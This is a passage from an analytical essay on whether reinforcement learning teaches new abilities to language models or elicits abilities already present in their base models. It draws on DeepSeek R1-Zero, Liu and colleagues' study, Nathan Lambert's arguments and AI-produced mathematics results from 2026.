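| R1 | RL on reasoning and preferences | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 |

Dev1 scored 59.0% on AIME, which DeepSeek correctly treats as a step down from R1-Zero. But Dev1 had no RL of its own. The researchers took correct solutions by R1-Zero, had people and another model rewrite them to be more readable, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the result. This produced about 70% of R1-Zero's gain on AIME. The experiment is cleaner than LIMO in one way, because it started from a true base model and the teacher was largely the same model after RL.

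Most of what R1-Zero gained could be conveyed in a few thousand examples, so RL probably did not teach the model a large body of mathematics. But DeepSeek needed millions of attempts to get those examples, so this doesn't show that V3-Base already had what R1-Zero gained.

The last stage seems much closer to alignment as Zhou and colleagues described it in 2023, since it raised the chat score by 25 points and the AIME score by less than 2.

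### "Wait" before reinforcement learning

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked whether the "aha moment" was already present before reinforcement learning. Earlier researchers had found self-reflective phrases in other base models, but nobody had tested V3-Base, the one DeepSeek used. Liu and colleagues ran it on 500 MATH questions. Given only the question, it answered less often than any other model they tried and tended to continue the text instead, which suggests that its pretraining contained little that resembled chat tuning. With DeepSeek's prompt, it answered, and a fair number of its responses included some self-reflection. It wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" in the middle of a problem about Pascal's triangle.

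RL therefore didn't create the habit of reflecting. The habit may have come from the web, and perhaps from other models, since DeepSeek acknowledges that its crawled pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base on the same questions, but Liu and colleagues found that this didn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, so counting the word "wait" is a poor way to measure reasoning, before or after RL.

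Liu and colleagues also attribute some of the growth in length to the usual form of GRPO, which divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers. When they removed this division, along with a second division that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and the scores held up.

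This can't fully explain R1-Zero's results. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Some of that jump may come from answers that the old limit had cut off, but the higher limit clearly helped.

Liu and colleagues' results for other models show that starting scores can be misleading. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths tests when given only the question and 0.0% with DeepSeek's prompt. RL that began with that prompt would produce a large improvement, but much of it would only restore performance that the prompt had suppressed. This objection applies less to V3-Base, because DeepSeek's prompt made it *more* likely to answer. In a separate experiment, extra pretraining on mathematics raised the level that a small Llama model could reach with RL.

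### Lambert's case for elicitation

In his Interconnects essay on elicitation, published two months after R1, Nathan Lambert compares post-training to a Formula 1 season. A team starts with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year on aerodynamics, and the best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. The analogy explains well how a company can improve a product so quickly without a new base model. It is a slightly odd picture of elicitation, since the engineers add new parts to the car during the season.

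Lambert thinks Zhou and colleagues had the right intuition for the wrong reasons. He argues that a few thousand examples can raise a model's scores on chat tests a lot, but that these gains don't always carry over to harder abilities. RL on some maths problems can get a base model to write out a full chain of thought and then do better on a range of reasoning tests, including logic puzzles. For that reason he won't call the change superficial, though he still calls the success of RL "the ultimate endorsement of the elicitation theory".

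Lambert cites one piece of evidence from his own work. Between the first and second versions of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, the average score on his team's tests rose from 35 to 48 "without touching the majority of pretraining". As with the benchmark curves, either teaching or eliciting could produce this large gain. Lambert also counts mid-training as part of post-training. If mid-training supplied some of the 13 points, Zhou and colleagues could credit them to pretraining.

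He also argues that models must already have mathematical ability before RL, because RL needs so few problems to bring it out. Researchers once tried to teach models mathematics with millions of supervised examples, up to 14.3 million in one case, whereas RL on a few thousand problems now gets much better results.

But as with RL on a single problem, the number of problems doesn't measure how much the model practiced. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, which is much closer to 14.3 million examples than "thousands against millions" suggests, and its attempts could run to tens of thousands of tokens. The comparison also isn't controlled, because the same base model wasn't trained both ways. It does show that people don't have to write out the mathematics for the model, which is consistent with elicitation but also with learning by practice.

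Lambert accepts the finding of Raghavendra and colleagues' benchmark study that post-training can teach new skills. He also says that the balance may eventually shift from eliciting towards teaching, though not in the near future.

### The view from late 2026

Post-training has since grown much larger. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University in November 2026, Lambert showed estimates of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. In these estimates, pretraining's share fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%.

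OpenAI's 2022 argument, that post-training is too small next to pretraining to teach much, no longer works for these companies. But the new figures don't prove that post-training does teach much, because a lot of RL compute adds no information to the model's weights. Lambert lists long attempts, automated graders and safety monitoring among the things that use compute. In one production run at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. If the only feedback is a pass or a fail, each attempt provides at most one bit of information.

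Lambert's slides also describe a new kind of recipe, in which developers train several specialist models with RL and then distil them into one. A specialist might discover a method by trial and error and the final model then learn it from the specialist. The answer to whether RL taught or elicited the method can therefore differ between the specialist and the final model, which is the one people use.

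In a course lecture, *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Lambert says RL works better now than in earlier attempts because training has become more stable and base models have become good enough. The second reason could support elicitation, but it could equally mean that base models are now good enough to learn from practice.

Three other people who train models discussed the limits of current methods on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that developers already see RL generalise in practice. He therefore thinks it unlikely that models will become extremely good at whatever developers put into a benchmark or training environment and at little else. He gives no example in that answer, and DeepSeek's experience was more mixed. It did little RL on software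 engineering, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek's earlier chat model.

Even if Millidge is right, wide generalisation is consistent with both views. RL may have elicited a general ability the model already had, or it may have taught a habit that is useful for nearly every task. Wide generalisation is mainly evidence against the idea that RL only trains models to do particular tasks.

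John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, said in the same discussion that models still can't check themselves well enough. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he had expected better models to need only "a little bit of data", or generalisation from other abilities, to get back on track after a mistake. R1-Zero partly confirmed this by learning to recheck its work without any demonstrations. If the skill is still incomplete, as Schulman later said, it is hard to believe that the base model already had a finished version. The third guest, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, was more concerned with how far today's models and RL are from the best learner that could run on a chip.

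### What solved problems can't tell us

By late 2026 the finished systems could do new mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems solved dozens of open problems in a few months, either alone or by heavily assisting people. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

No pretraining corpus contained that proof, so the models can't have recited it. This makes it a stronger result than any benchmark score, since benchmark answers could have leaked into the training data. But the result comes from a whole system and doesn't show which training stage supplied the ability. To find out, someone would have to give the base model the same problems, tools and number of attempts. Outsiders can't do this because the companies haven't released the base models.

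Outside researchers can't reconstruct the training data either, even for DeepSeek, which has been relatively open. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, says R1-Zero learned from reasoning data "from unknown sources". The revised DeepSeek paper lists 80,000 to 90,000 reasoning problems, but it also says the run made 1.6 passes over the data, which at 32 questions a step works out to about 208,000 problems.

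OpenAI disclosed less about the 372 mathematical results it released on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and produced results for roughly one in eleven.

Search and checking also make these results harder to interpret. A system that can recognise a correct proof needs to find one only once, as in pass@k. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, which is too few for the swarms of 10,000 agents behind some earlier work but still enough for many attempts. If an attempt takes 100,000 tokens, 20 million tokens allow 200 attempts, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time would have an 87% chance of finding a proof. A model that succeeds half the time would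 find one in a few attempts. The published proof could look the same in both cases, even though the second model is 50 times as likely to succeed on each attempt.

A finished paper may also contain several kinds of work. According to OpenAI's August announcement of ten results, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people then used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it wrote formal versions afterwards.

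Even developers with access to the base model might not be able to settle whether RL teaches or elicits an ability. DeepSeek's web crawl picked up answers by other companies' models in 2024, before much text from reasoning models was online. The training data of a base model from 2026 probably includes a lot of text that earlier models could write only after RL. If that base model solves a hard problem without post-training, the ability was "already in the base model", but RL on earlier models may have first produced it.
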